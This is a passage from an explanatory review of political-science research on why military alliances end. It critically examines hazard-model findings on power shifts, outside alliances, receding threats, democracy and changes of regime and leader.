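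This calculation uses the 4.6 per cent average as the rate for alliances in which no member's power had changed. That average includes years in which a member's power had changed, so the rate for unchanged alliances must be lower. If power had changed in half of all alliance-years, the annual rates would be about 3.2 per cent without a change and 6.1 per cent with one, and the chances of lasting ten years would be about 72 and 54 per cent. These chances are a little closer together than in the original calculation, and both are higher.

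The 95 per cent confidence interval for the hazard ratio, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from an 18 per cent increase to a tripling. The interval for regime change runs from a 6 per cent increase to a 123 per cent increase. Both conditions probably endanger alliances, but the size of each effect is very uncertain.

The 226 per cent increase in risk from a new outside alliance lasts only one year. At the average rate, a single new alliance would raise that year's risk to about 15 per cent and lower the original alliance's ten-year chance of survival from 62 to about 55 per cent. A lasting change in power raises the risk by a smaller percentage, but it would have about three times as much effect over the decade.

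The power result also does not distinguish rising power from falling power. Leeds and Savun gave reasons why both should strain an alliance, but they did not estimate the two effects separately. If half the changes were rises that had no effect on the hazard and half were declines that multiplied it by 2.76, the average would still be about 1.88. The measure also treats a change in either member alike, so it cannot be used to test Morrow's theory that an alliance between a strong and a weak state depends mainly on the strong one's power.

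A state's share of world capabilities can fall because other states have grown. If both allies' shares grow by 12 per cent, the alliance counts as changed even though the balance between them has not. The result supports the broad claim that alliances are at greater risk once their members' power has changed since the signing, but a forecaster could not use it to judge whether a rising ally is more likely to leave than a declining one.

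### New allies as cause or symptom

Leeds and Savun call the size of the new-alliance effect "probably misleading". They suspect that some states look for new partners because they already want to leave an existing alliance, in which case the new alliance is a sign of the coming break rather than its cause. Annual data show the order of events more often than five-year periods do, but not when a government renounces a treaty in March and signs with another state that October.

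A new alliance may sometimes itself violate the old one, because some treaties forbid a member to join a coalition directed against its partner. The supposed cause, the new alliance, and its effect, the violation, would then be the same event.

*Holding Hands While Parting Ways* (Chen 2016) reanalyses the part of the data from 1945 to 2001. It estimates the probability that allies will keep, revise or abrogate their treaty in a given year, using 125 bilateral treaties. In a year when a member formed an alliance with an outside state, the estimated probability of revision rose from 1.1 to 6.9 per cent. The probability of abrogation rose only from 2.0 to 2.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

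The separate models in the preprint show the same pattern. A new outside alliance multiplies the hazard of renegotiation by about six and that of violation by about two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. New alliances therefore seem to be associated more with renegotiating old treaties than with violating them, a distinction lost in the combined figure of 226 per cent.

Chen's explanation is that the old allies learn from a new alliance what a member now needs for its security, which makes it easier for them to agree on new terms. The result also holds when Chen uses new alliances from the previous year to predict revisions, so it cannot come only from revisions that preceded the new alliance within the same year. But that test would not detect a government that had decided to reorganise its foreign policy and took two years to renegotiate with everyone involved.

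One of Chen's historical cases, the alliance between Britain and Japan, suggests that an outside tie can be a cause. The two countries signed it in 1902 to deter Russian expansion in East Asia. They revised it in 1905, after Japan's victories over Russia had eased British fears, and again in 1911, four years before it was due for renewal. Chen lists Britain's decision to sign an arbitration treaty with the United States as one reason for the second revision. A decade later, the United States pressed Britain to give up the alliance, although both allies had hoped to keep it. An arbitration treaty is not an alliance under ATOP's definition, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is not an example of the statistical finding.

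### Which alliances members break

Leeds and Savun scored democracy and peacetime coordination on three-point scales. An alliance contains no democracies, one or two, and its treaty requires no peacetime coordination, a moderate amount or a high level. The coefficients imply that the percentages printed for these two variables are the effects of moving one step, although the table describes them as the effects of moving from the lowest value to the highest. The coefficient for democracy is −0.787, which gives a hazard ratio of about 0.455 for one step and matches the printed fall of 55 per cent. Two steps multiply the hazard by 0.455 squared, or 0.21, a fall of 79 per cent. The printed increase of 102 per cent for coordination is likewise the effect of one step, and moving from none to a high level would roughly quadruple the hazard of violation.

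The most likely explanation is that a label in the table is wrong. If so, 55 per cent is the reduction in the hazard associated with one democratic member, and the preprint understates the difference between alliances of two democracies and alliances of none. That larger difference is less certain, however, because only 7 per cent of the alliances, about 21 treaties, joined two democracies, and the model assumes that the second democracy reduces the hazard by the same proportion as the first.

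Alliances between a major and a minor power had a 59 per cent lower hazard of violation than alliances between states of the same rank. This supports Morrow's finding about asymmetry, which Bennett apparently could not reproduce. Allies of equal rank broke their treaties at about 2.4 times the rate of unequal allies. If independent shifts in power were the only reason for the difference, as in the earlier illustration of Morrow's theory, equal allies' rate could be at most twice that of unequal allies. The confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 4, so a ratio of two remains possible. But Leeds and Savun, like Morrow, measured only rank, so the reason for the difference remains uncertain.

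The results for issue linkage are the best argument for estimating violation and renegotiation separately. Forty-seven per cent of the treaties link military promises to other matters, such as trade, a territorial settlement or the rights of minorities. These treaties had a 62 per cent lower hazard of violation, but their hazard of renegotiation was no lower and may have been higher. Analysing premature termination alone would have shown a modest reduction of 32 per cent and hidden this contrast. Friendlier governments may be more willing to sign broad treaties, so linkage itself may not explain the whole difference.

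The models do not clearly separate the effect of a change in power on violation from its effect on renegotiation. The effect is statistically significant for violation and not for renegotiation, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. The effect on renegotiation could be anything from a fall of about 36 per cent to an increase of about 165 per cent, so shifts in power may also lead allies to rewrite treaties.

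Alliances with more peacetime military coordination were more likely to end in violation, contrary to what Leeds and Savun expected and what the institutionalization model predicts. Leeds and Savun used ATOP's measure of coordination, which is more direct than Bennett's proxy, an alliance's age.

Leeds and Savun have no firm explanation for the doubled hazard, but they suggest that ambitious treaties may collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out, as happened when Syria and Libya agreed on complete military integration in 1980. If that were the main reason, coordination should raise the hazard much more in an alliance's first years than later, yet they found no sign in the violation model that its effect varies with the alliance's age. Using the same measure of coordination on later data, from 1945 to 2001, Chen found no significant effect. This is a reason not to treat the doubled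 hazard as a general rule, though Chen's study is not a strict replication because its outcomes and control variables differ.

### Why renegotiation is harder to predict

Only three of the nine conditions in the table have a significant effect on renegotiation. Among the predictions about treaty terms, the best supported is that fixed-term agreements are renegotiated more often. Leeds and Savun estimate that specifying a duration raises the hazard of renegotiation by 168 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 2 per cent to about 600 per cent. Such imprecise estimates are to be expected, because their data contain at most 75 renegotiations from which to estimate the effects of ten conditions. They estimate that ratification reduces the hazard by 60 per cent, which is in the expected direction but not significant at the usual level.

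Another difficulty is that allies can renegotiate either to weaken their commitments or to strengthen them. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, for instance, expanded their 1967 defence treaty ten years later, which Chen describes as consolidating their alliance. There is no reason to expect the conditions that drive allies apart to predict an agreement of that kind.

When Leeds and Savun looked only at renegotiations that weakened the members' obligations, the pattern was more like the one for violation. This fits the idea that allies who might otherwise break a treaty sometimes agree to loosen it. But they had only 39 cases and declined to draw conclusions.

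The premature termination model also combines broken and renegotiated alliances, since 75 of its 180 endings are renegotiations. Some of the allies that renegotiated had moved closer together, so the 88 per cent increase associated with a change in power is not an increase in the risk of a breakup. The estimates for violation come closer to measuring that risk, although they omit treaties that allies quietly weakened by agreement.

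### Constant effects and the published article

The Cox model assumes that each condition's proportional effect on risk stays the same over an alliance's life, which may not be true of every condition. If a change of regime mostly endangers young alliances, a single ratio will understate the risk early on and overstate it later. Leeds and Savun tested this assumption and found problems with regime change, democracy and peacetime coordination in the renegotiation model. They report that letting these three effects vary with time did not change the results. They also fitted a model that allows for the unmeasured differences discussed earlier, which could make some alliances more fragile than others, and found no evidence of them.

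The test for constant effects requires the researcher to choose a scale for time, such as years or their logarithm. *Reassessing Schoenfeld residual tests of proportional hazards in political science* (Park and Hendry 2015) shows that this choice, which researchers have usually made without giving a reason, can change the conclusion, so passing the test does not settle whether an effect is constant. *Proper Specification of Non-proportional Hazards Corrections in Duration Models* (Jin and Boehmke 2016) reports that the alliance study was among those Park and Hendry replicated. It also shows by simulation that letting an effect vary with time can produce badly biased estimates if the researcher sets up the data incorrectly. The hazard ratios are therefore best read as averages over alliances of different ages.

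All these percentages come from the preprint, not the revised 2007 article. The sample seems to have stayed the same, since the table of endings that Chen reprints from the article has identical counts. The mean durations in that table are also identical, so the published article has the same inconsistency in those averages.

Leeds and Savun emphasize opportunistic abrogation more in the article's abstract than they did in the preprint. They report that it is more likely after a change in power, a change in domestic institutions or the formation of a new outside alliance, and less likely with democracy and issue linkage. This confirms the direction of five of the results but not their size. The abstract doesn't mention asymmetry, peacetime coordination or fixed terms, so those three findings depend more heavily on the preprint. The tables in the 2007 article are the better source for exact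 percentages, because the revision may have changed the estimates even though the sample stayed the same.

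## Whether alliances end when the threat recedes

A fall in external threat, the tenth condition that Leeds and Savun tested, is the one most closely tied to the purpose of alliances. Walt's *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (1997) puts it first among the reasons alliances dissolve. He argues that governments accept the burdens of membership because they need help against an outside threat, and have less reason to do so once that threat shrinks. Leeds and Savun agree with this framework but point out that Walt supports it only with anecdotes. Testing it statistically requires a measure of how threatened each state was in each year, which no archive contains.

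### How threat can end an alliance

Walt defines the threat a state poses by its relative power, proximity, offensive capabilities and perceived intentions. The enemy may become weaker, which is why wartime alliances usually dissolve after a victory, or the allies may decide it is less aggressive than they had feared. They may also find other ways to protect themselves. During the Cold War, some experts predicted that nuclear weapons would make great-power alliances obsolete, a view Walt considers exaggerated.

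Members may also begin to fear an ally that grows much stronger than they are. Walt cites Germany before the First World War as an example of rising power causing realignment. Germany's growing strength and apparent aggressiveness helped undo Bismarck's network of alliances and bring Britain, France and Russia together against it.

Offensive alliances should be especially fragile, because defeating the target removes the reason for the partnership and gives the victors spoils to quarrel over. The alliance that Prussia and Italy formed in 1866 ended within the year. Bulgaria went to war with Serbia and Greece soon after the three defeated Turkey in 1913.

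But Walt also describes alliances that collapsed because the enemy became too strong. Spain and Prussia left the First Coalition against revolutionary France after French victories in 1794 and 1795 convinced them that further resistance was useless. He treats such cases as a loss of credibility, since the allies no longer believed the alliance could protect them.

If both arguments are right, the hazard of an alliance ending may rise whether the threat falls or grows. Suppose the hazard is 4 per cent a year when the threat has not changed since the signing, and 8 per cent when it has fallen or risen by half. A straight line fitted to those three points is flat, so a model that assumed a straight-line relationship would show no effect, even though large changes in either direction doubled the risk.

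### Disputes, wars and named enemies

According to Leeds and Savun, Bennett counted a state as a potential threat to another if the two had previously had a militarized dispute, meaning a confrontation in which one side threatened, displayed or used force. Leeds and Savun object that alliances deter disputes, so the absence of disputes during an alliance does not show that the threat has gone.

This problem could bias the results as well as add noise. An alliance that deters its enemy for thirty years may have no disputes with it. A researcher who treated the lack of disputes as a lack of threat would record a low threat and a long-lived alliance. A weaker alliance might have frequent disputes and then break up. Across many such cases, low threat would appear to keep alliances together, which is the opposite of the prediction.

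*Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* found some support for one capability-aggregation hypothesis, but another variable had the reverse of its expected effect. A list of enemies based on disputes may help explain these mixed results, and the two opposing dangers in Walt's argument may also help explain them.

Bennett also tested the effect of a war ending, which is easier to date than a decline in threat. His abstract does not report the result separately, so this could be the supported hypothesis, the reversed one or neither. The end of a war is an imperfect measure of receding threat because victorious allies face less danger than before, while defeated allies usually face more. Combining them could hide an effect that exists only after victories. The measure also misses peacetime changes, such as the decline of the Soviet Union.

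Treaties that name an enemy are the most direct evidence of what the signatories feared. But only 90 of the 304 alliances that Leeds and Savun studied name one, so relying on these treaties would mean discarding 70 per cent of the sample. These treaties also do not show how dangerous the enemy still was ten years later.

### Adding up unfriendly states

Leeds and Savun therefore built a measure that needs neither a dispute nor a named enemy. For each alliance member in each year, they took these steps:

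1. They listed the states with which it might reasonably expect a conflict, namely its neighbours and the major powers. Most conflicts involve one or the other, because few states can project force over long distances.
2. They removed any state with which it shared an alliance.
3. They removed states with a similar foreign policy, using a similarity score called S, which runs from −1 to 1. Only states scoring below 0.775 stayed on the list. That figure is the median for all pairs of neighbours and pairs involving a major power between 1816 and 2000.
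4. They added up the remaining states' shares of world capabilities.
5. They compared the total with the total in the year of the signing. If it had fallen by more than 30 per cent for either member, they counted the alliance as facing a reduced threat.

The threat to a state can be measured as the total share of world capabilities held by states hostile to it. If three hostile states hold 5, 3 and 2 per cent when the state signs an alliance, the total is 10 per cent. A hostile state can lower this total by becoming weaker or by changing its policies, so the measure reflects both power and intentions.

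| Change since the signing | New hostile total | Fall | Counts as a reduced threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest state becomes friendly | 5% | 50% | Yes |
| The middle state becomes friendly | 7% | 30% | No, because the fall must exceed 30% |
| The smallest state becomes friendly | 8% | 20% | No |
| The largest state stays hostile but shrinks to 1.5% | 6.5% | 35% | Yes |
| The largest state becomes friendly and a state with 4% becomes hostile | 9% | 10% | No |

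The last row shows a serious weakness in the measure. If the treaty was directed against the largest state, its original purpose has gone, yet the total has hardly changed. Walt expects a change in either the identity or the size of the main threat to endanger an alliance. Conversely, if the allies had joined forces against the smallest state, reconciliation with the largest would count as a reduced threat even though their common enemy was as hostile as before. The measure totals each member's enemies separately and does not identify which enemies they share.

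Another problem is that the cut-off for friendliness removes a state from the total when its score rises from 0.77 to 0.78, but still counts a state in full when its score rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The total also ignores the strength of the state under threat. If the hostile states' share of world capabilities falls from 10 to 6 per cent and the alliance member's falls from 4 to 2.4 per cent, the measure shows a 40 per cent reduction in threat, even though the hostile states are still two and a half times as strong as the member.

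The measure also depends partly on alliances. When a state signs a treaty with a hostile neighbour, the neighbour is immediately excluded from the total because allies do not count as threats. Researchers also usually calculate S by comparing two states' alliance commitments. Changing sides may therefore lower the measured threat to a government.

Leeds and Savun count a new outside alliance as a separate condition only in the year a member signs it, but the lower threat total can last for years. Part of the apparent effect of a reduced threat could therefore be a delayed effect of realignment.

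### A 62 per cent increase, at one cut-off

The estimated 62 per cent increase in the hazard of premature termination has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 132 per cent. The estimate is lower than the 88 per cent for a change in members' power, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence of which factor matters more.

Walt counts the effects of an ally's growing strength as part of changing threat, whereas Leeds and Savun measure members' power separately from outside threat. Their 62 per cent is the effect of a decline in outside threat when the power variable and the other conditions stay the same.

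They chose a cut-off of 30 per cent because the threat totals fluctuate so much that, at low cut-offs, most of the alliances would count as having had a decrease. They also tried other cut-offs between 10 and 50 per cent. The estimated effect was positive each time but statistically significant only at 30 per cent. The power result held at every cut-off they tried.

Trying several cut-offs makes it more likely that one will produce a significant result by chance. At the 30 per cent cut-off, the estimate and its standard error imply a p-value of about 0.008, so an estimate this large would occur less than one time in a hundred if threat had no effect. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of cut-offs tried, and the result would stay below the usual limit of 0.05 with up to six. Leeds and Savun do not say how many they tried, so chance is a possible explanation, though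 the correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap as much as these do.

Leeds and Savun describe the measure as approximate and probably very noisy, but still see the result as some support for the hypothesis. Noise can hide a real effect. Suppose the true hazard is 8 per cent after a fall in threat and 4 per cent otherwise, with half of all alliance-years in each group. If the measure puts a quarter of each group in the wrong category, the observed hazards will be 7 and 5 per cent, and the hazard ratio will appear to be 1.4 instead of 2.

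This defence works only if the mistakes are unrelated to whether alliances end. That is doubtful, because a government that moves towards a former enemy may lower its measured threat and abandon its old ally as part of the same decision.

The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because the standard errors account for repeated observations of the same alliance but not for events that affect many alliances at once. Every major power is on the initial list of possible enemies for every other state, so the collapse or reorientation of one can reduce measured threat for many alliances. If forty alliances experience the same fall in the same year, they provide much less independent evidence than forty separate falls would.

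### Violation and renegotiation

The separate models give coefficients of 0.317 for violation (standard error 0.245) and 0.514 for renegotiation (standard error 0.285), which correspond to increases of 37 and 67 per cent in the hazard. Neither is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the renegotiation estimate is significant at the 10 per cent level and has an asterisk in the results table. A reader might conclude that allies respond to a fading threat by renegotiating their treaty rather than breaking it.

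The estimates do not support the conclusion that threat affects the hazards of renegotiation and violation differently. They differ by 0.197, and if they are roughly independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.38 (the square root of 0.245² + 0.285²). A gap at least that large would occur about 60 per cent of the time even if threat affected both hazards equally. The hazard ratio for renegotiation could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the ratio for violation.

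Combining the two kinds of ending produces a significant result mainly because the combined model includes more endings. The result is better evidence that a reduced threat puts the existing treaty at risk than that it leads allies to betray each other.

### When the alliance has done its job

All three models leave out the ending that best fits Walt's argument, in which allies defeat their enemy and let the treaty expire on schedule. Leeds and Savun treat all 47 fulfilled alliances, including these, as censored. This makes sense in a study of decisions to leave early, but it removes many of the cases relevant to the broader question of whether alliances outlast the threat.

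Suppose that in a given year ten alliances have lost their enemy and ten still face one. Among the first ten, six expire on schedule, members break two early, and two continue. Among the other ten, members break two early and eight continue. The hazard of premature termination is 20 per cent in both groups, so the hazard ratio is 1 and losing the enemy seems to make no difference. If scheduled expiries also count as endings, the hazards are 80 and 20 per cent, and the ratio is 4.

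The censoring could also lower the estimated effect on premature termination, because an alliance with no enemy left might have been unusually likely to break up if its term had been longer.

Leeds and Savun also tested whether the same ten conditions predict fulfilment. Only regime change and cooperation on non-military matters had statistically significant effects, which Leeds and Savun took as further evidence that premature and scheduled endings have different causes. The lack of a significant effect for threat is surprising, because the main reason they give for an alliance ending in fulfilment is that the situation it was meant for no longer exists.

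This result is not good evidence that threat is irrelevant. With at most 47 endings, the model could easily miss a substantial effect. The category also includes alliances in which a member had lost interest and waited for the term to run out. The timing is misleading too, because a treaty's expiry date is usually set in advance. If the threat disappears in the third year of a ten-year treaty, the allies may not part until the tenth, and the model counts seven years in which the threat was reduced but the alliance did not end.

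The method also cannot detect a change in threat for alliances that begin and end in the same calendar year, because it compares each year's threat total with the total for the year of signing. It would miss a case like the 1866 pact between Prussia and Italy, even if the allies had completely beaten their enemy.

A treaty can also remain in force after its members stop cooperating. Walt counts informal partnerships as alliances and observes that one can often learn little from a formal agreement about how committed its members are. If two governments stop planning together after their enemy collapses but never renounce their open-ended treaty, Walt could say the alliance has eroded, while in ATOP it would count as having survived.

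NATO outlasted the Soviet Union, the threat it was formed to counter. Walt suggested that alliances may persist after a threat recedes because members still benefit from them, or because domestic politics and misjudgement preserve an alliance that has become a burden. Leeds and Savun's sample excludes multilateral treaties such as NATO, so NATO's survival did not affect the 62 per cent estimate.

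A closer test of Walt's claim could use the 90 treaties that name an enemy, track that enemy's strength and policies each year, and count scheduled endings as well as early ones. It would also need to separate falls in threat from rises. If these treaties ended in the same proportions as the full sample, they would provide about 53 premature terminations and 14 fulfilments. Even if the threat had fallen in half of the alliance-years, the hazard ratio would have to reach about 1.7 for premature termination and about 2.9 for fulfilment to be statistically significant. An effect as large as the one Leeds and Savun estimated could therefore go undetected.

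## Democracy, regime change and new leaders

A government's interest in an alliance also depends on domestic politics, which can change even when the enemy does not. The literature often conflates three questions: whether democracies keep their alliances longer than other states do, whether an alliance suffers when a member changes its form of government, and whether it suffers when a new leader takes office under the existing rules. The answers can differ. A democracy may replace its leader every few years under one constitution, while a dictatorship may keep the same ruler for thirty years and then lose the ruler, the constitution and its allies within months.

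### Reasons to trust or doubt a democratic ally

The older view is that democracies make poor allies. According to Harrison's review of the debate, Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought that elections changed the government too often for it to maintain a consistent foreign policy or long-term agreements. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, describes a similar worry that because voters change their minds, leaders who answer to them may find it hard to sustain a commitment.

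The case for democratic allies rests partly on institutions, and Harrison takes four arguments for it from Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003). Democratic politics is open, so outsiders can examine what a government decides. Leaders who act against their voters' wishes may lose popularity or office, which political scientists call audience costs. Clear rules govern the succession of leaders and senior officials, so policy seldom changes much in a short time. And a constitution settles who has the power to make agreements with other countries. Martin (2000) adds that governments carry out their commitments more faithfully when legislatures constrain them more tightly, although her evidence comes from the United States and the European Union, which Harrison considers unusual cases. Some of these arguments are disputed, and Trachtenberg, for example, has challenged the idea that audience costs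 have much effect.

Other scholars emphasize values, arguing that states apply the norms of their domestic politics abroad. Citizens of a democracy expect contracts to bind and the losers of an election to accept the result, so their governments should treat treaties as binding too. Two democracies should also find it easier to settle their differences, because each has seen the other compromise before.

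If democratic institutions make a government keep its word, it should do so with any ally, whereas a commitment to democratic values should help most when both allies share it.

### Which alliances last longest

Gaubatz found that military alliances between democracies outlasted both mixed alliances and alliances between non-democracies. Reed (1997) sought to extend and cross-validate this result in *Alliance Duration and Democracy* and also found that alliances between democracies last longer. Leeds and Savun similarly found a lower hazard of violation for each democratic member.

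Gaubatz's ranking does not settle whether democracies are reliable in general or only towards one another. For example, if members decide independently whether to leave, and democracies leave at a rate of 2 per cent a year and other states at 4 per cent, alliances of two democracies will end at about 4 per cent a year, mixed ones at 6 per cent and those of two non-democracies at 8 per cent. If democracies are reliable only towards other democracies, the figures become 4, 8 and 8 per cent. Pairs of democracies last longest in both cases, so the two explanations can be distinguished only by comparing mixed alliances with those that have no democratic member. Leeds and Savun's model cannot make this comparison because it treats the first and the second democracy in an alliance alike.

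The comparison also depends on when a researcher records each member's form of government. For example, two alliances between dictatorships might last five and twenty-five years, with the members of both becoming democracies after fifteen years. A researcher who classified each alliance by its members' latest regime during the alliance would count a short alliance between dictatorships and a long one between democracies. Democracy would appear to prolong alliances even though it had no effect. Leeds and Savun avoided this error by updating the classification each year, which would count the first fifteen years of the longer alliance as years between dictatorships.

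Updating does not address the possibility that secure alliances help to create democracies. Harrison cites Gibler and Wolford (2006) as suggesting that states form alliances first and become democratic afterwards. If a dependable ally makes it safer for a government to share power at home, the alliances that contain democracies will tend to be the ones that were already dependable. Alliances with democratic members would then last longer even if democracy did nothing to prolong them.

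Harrison points out that the best-known case studies of democratic commitments all include the United States, and that having the world's dominant power as a partner could explain why those commitments held. The same concern applies to statistics on duration. If a large share of the alliances between democracies include the United States, they may have lasted partly because of American power or the length of the Cold War. Comparing alliances of democracies that do not include the United States with other alliances signed in the same decades would help test this.

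### Institutions or a shared identity

In *Nonproportional Hazards and Event History Analysis in International Relations*, Box-Steffensmeier, Reiter and Zorn (2003) reanalyzed Bennett's data to test whether democracy protects an alliance more as the alliance ages. They were trying to separate two explanations for democratic reliability, common identity and political institutions. The effect of common identity should grow as allies work together, whereas the effect of elections, legislatures and constitutions should be present from the start because they already exist when the alliance is signed. The researchers found no sign that democracy's effect grows with time and took this as evidence for institutions.

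The test relaxes the Cox model's assumption of constant proportional effects. The logarithm of the hazard ratio becomes b + c × ln(t), where t is the alliance's age. Democracy has the same proportional effect at every age if c is zero, and becomes more protective as the alliance ages if c is negative. For instance, if the hazard ratio were 0.7 in the first year and c were −0.2, democracy would reduce the hazard by 30 per cent in that year and by about 62 per cent in the twentieth.

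Failing to detect such growth is weak evidence against it, because alliances between democracies are few and seldom end. Identity could deepen considerably without being detectable in such data. In a hypothetical sample, five alliances between democracies and sixty others end before their tenth year, and the same numbers end later. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is then about 0.47 in each period (the square root of 1/5 + 1/60), and about 0.66 for the difference between the periods. If democracy reduced the hazard by 30 per cent in the early period, it would have to reduce it by about 81 per cent in the later one for a conventional test to detect the difference.

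Unmeasured differences between alliances can also make a growing effect of democracy look constant, because they can make the observed effect shrink over time. Take the earlier example of fragile and sturdy alliances, with chances of ending of 50 and 10 per cent in each five-year period. If democracy permanently halves both chances, the observed hazard in the first period is 15 per cent for democratic alliances and 30 per cent for the others. But fragile alliances disappear faster from the non-democratic group, so its survivors are increasingly the sturdy ones. By the fourth period the observed hazards are 11.6 and 15.9 per cent, and democracy appears to reduce the hazard by only 27 per cent instead of half. Leeds and Savun found no evidence of such unmeasured differences in their data, which makes this objection less pressing than the shortage of cases.

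Even a precise estimate of zero growth would leave the theoretical question partly open. Two democracies may have seen each other as kindred states for decades before they signed a treaty, so shared identity could also be at full strength from the first day. And institutions can grow stronger as ministries and parliamentary committees get used to a treaty. The timing test counts against the version of the identity argument in which the alliance itself creates the bond.

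### Keeping the treaty and joining the war

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, object to measuring allies' reliability by how long their alliances last. They argue that states write alliances down to make their promises more believable, so a treaty's duration should reflect how much its signatories gain from putting the promise in writing. They also argue that democracies gain the most from doing so.

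In a hypothetical example, a dictatorship without a treaty helps its friends in 80 per cent of wars, and a democracy does so in 50 per cent. A treaty raises these figures to 85 and 75 per cent, a gain of 5 percentage points for the dictatorship and 25 for the democracy. The democracy and its partner therefore have far more reason to keep their treaty in force. Their treaty might last for decades even though the democracy is still less reliable than the dictatorship.

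Gartzke and Gleditsch offer two related reasons why a democracy's informal promises may be weak. First, most voters will not put in the time or acquire the knowledge needed to follow foreign policy, which gives well-organized interest groups an advantage. Second, elections regularly bring new governments to power, and each has an incentive to direct benefits to its own backers. A promise that suited one government's backers may not suit the next government's.

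They accept that democracy can both strengthen and weaken a state's commitments, and that only evidence can show which effect is greater. They therefore examined whether states intervened in wars on behalf of their allies, and found democracies less reliable than other states.

This result is compatible with Gaubatz's. Suppose there are 100 alliances of democracies and 100 of other states. Members break 10 of the democratic alliances and 30 of the others in peacetime, and 20 allies in each group are attacked. The democracies help 12 of theirs, and the other states help 15. Democratic treaties survive more often (90 per cent against 70), but democracies help attacked allies less often (60 per cent against 75). Which group is more reliable depends on whether the partner wants a treaty that stays in force, with whatever deterrence it provides, or troops once a war has begun.

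Intervention is also an imperfect measure because it covers only alliances whose members went to war, and enemies may already have doubted those alliances. Researchers also have to account for what each treaty required, since a state that promised only to consult does not break its word by staying out of a war.

Harrison counts only the cases in which a state called on a treaty and its ally didn't respond, which comes close to what Gartzke and Gleditsch wanted to measure. He studied alliances from 1816 to 1991 using a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. He found little evidence for the existing theories of how democracies behave in an alliance, so his result supports neither side. It also doesn't establish that democracies and other states are equally reliable, because such failures are uncommon and a model based on so few cases could miss a real difference.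 The evidence that democracies keep their treaties in force is stronger than the evidence on how they behave when an ally calls for help.

### When the form of government changes

A coup that ends a democracy might also end alliances the democracy had kept for decades. Siverson and Starr (1994), in *Regime Change and the Restructuring of Alliances*, found that states tended to restructure their alliances after a change of regime. They studied each state's whole set of alliances rather than the life of one treaty.

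A new government may restructure its alliances by dropping an old ally, signing with a new one, or both, so a state that adds a partner and keeps all its earlier ones has restructured its alliances without ending any. This may partly explain why Siverson and Starr found an effect of regime change and Bennett, who studied the duration of individual alliances, found no significant one. Leeds and Savun later did find a higher hazard of violation when they compared each member's regime with the one in place at the signing.

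The average effect of regime change probably combines opposite effects. A dictatorship allied with a democracy may become a democracy and grow closer to its partner, while a coup in one of two allied democracies may weaken the alliance. If the first kind of change halved the hazard of the alliance ending, the second doubled it, and the two were equally common, the average hazard would be 25 per cent higher than without any change, a figure that describes neither group. A better measure would record whether the change made the allies' governments more or less alike.

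Scales of democracy and autocracy also miss some of the upheavals most likely to matter for alliances. When an army officer overthrows a king and rules just as absolutely, the scores may hardly change, even though the king's circle has lost power and the officer owes them nothing. Conversely, when a ruling party introduces free elections, wins them, and governs for the same supporters as before, the scores change a great deal although the government's interests stay almost the same.

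Most revolutions change both the institutions and the leaders' supporters, so in a study that measures only institutions, the effect of new supporters may look like an effect of institutions. Suppose the hazard of an alliance ending is 3 per cent a year in normal times and 9 per cent after power passes to a different part of society, and that institutions have no effect. If eight out of ten regime changes bring new groups to power, the average hazard after a regime change is 7.8 per cent (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3). A researcher would find that regime change multiplies the hazard by 2.6 and might wrongly conclude that the form of government was responsible.

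### Whose support the leader needs

Testing that possibility requires a record of which groups support each leader. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura described such a record, CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support), in a 2016 article, *Measuring change in source of leader support*. A leader's source of support is the group or groups in society on which the leader depends to stay in office. Whenever one leader succeeds another, coders record whether the new leader draws support mainly from different groups than the predecessor did.

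In democracies, the leader's party is the main guide to whether the source of support has changed. When John Major succeeded Margaret Thatcher as British prime minister in 1990, it stayed the same because both led the Conservative Party. It changed when Tony Blair's Labour Party won the 1997 election. Non-democracies require more judgement. A successor from the same ruling party, royal family or military junta normally counts as continuity, but a leader from outside it may represent another region, class, ethnic group or political movement.

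The table sets a change of supporters beside the two other kinds of change that researchers have measured.

| Event | New leader? | New source of support? | New form of government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prime minister resigns and the party chooses a successor | Yes | No | No |
| The opposition wins an election | Yes | Yes | No |
| A rival movement overthrows a dictator and sets up another dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
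| A ruling party introduces free elections and wins them | No | No | Yes |
| A revolution replaces a monarchy with an elected government | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coding the third row is harder than coding the second. Parties publish their names and programmes, but a dictator's real backers may be a handful of generals or businessmen, and outsiders may have to infer who they are from what the new ruler does. If a coder treated a new ruler's decision to renounce old alliances as evidence of new backers, the coding itself would create a link between the two. Party, family and region are safer evidence because they do not depend on the policy under study.

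Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, used an earlier version of these data to study bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. In non-democracies, the arrival of a leader whose supporters differed from the previous leader's was associated with decisions to abrogate alliances before their scheduled end, but in democracies it had no effect on the probability of early termination.

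Democracies change leaders often, and the new leaders frequently represent different interests, but the alliances survive, contrary to Tocqueville's worry. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, attribute this to two features of democratic government. Candidates usually have to attract voters beyond their core supporters, which gives new leaders less incentive to change course. Legislatures, courts and officials can also delay or block a leader who wants to do so. A dictator with new backers faces fewer such obstacles.

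The contrast between the two groups should be read as cautiously as Leeds and Savun's separate estimates for violation and renegotiation, because one effect can be statistically significant and the other not even when the two don't reliably differ. Democracies change ruling parties often, so researchers can observe many handovers, but their alliances break so seldom that the estimate for them may still be imprecise. The claim that democratic institutions weaken the effect of a handover therefore needs a direct test of the difference between the groups.

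The finding also matters more to an ally if the added risk lasts. Suppose an alliance has a 3 per cent risk of ending each year, and the risk triples when new groups take power after ten years. If the increase lasts for one year, the alliance's chance of surviving twenty years falls from 54 to 51 per cent. If the risk stays at 9 per cent for as long as the new groups hold power, the chance falls to 29 per cent. The first pattern would suggest that a new leader who doesn't leave the alliance in the first year will probably stay, while the second would give the ally reason to worry for years.

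### Beyond alliances

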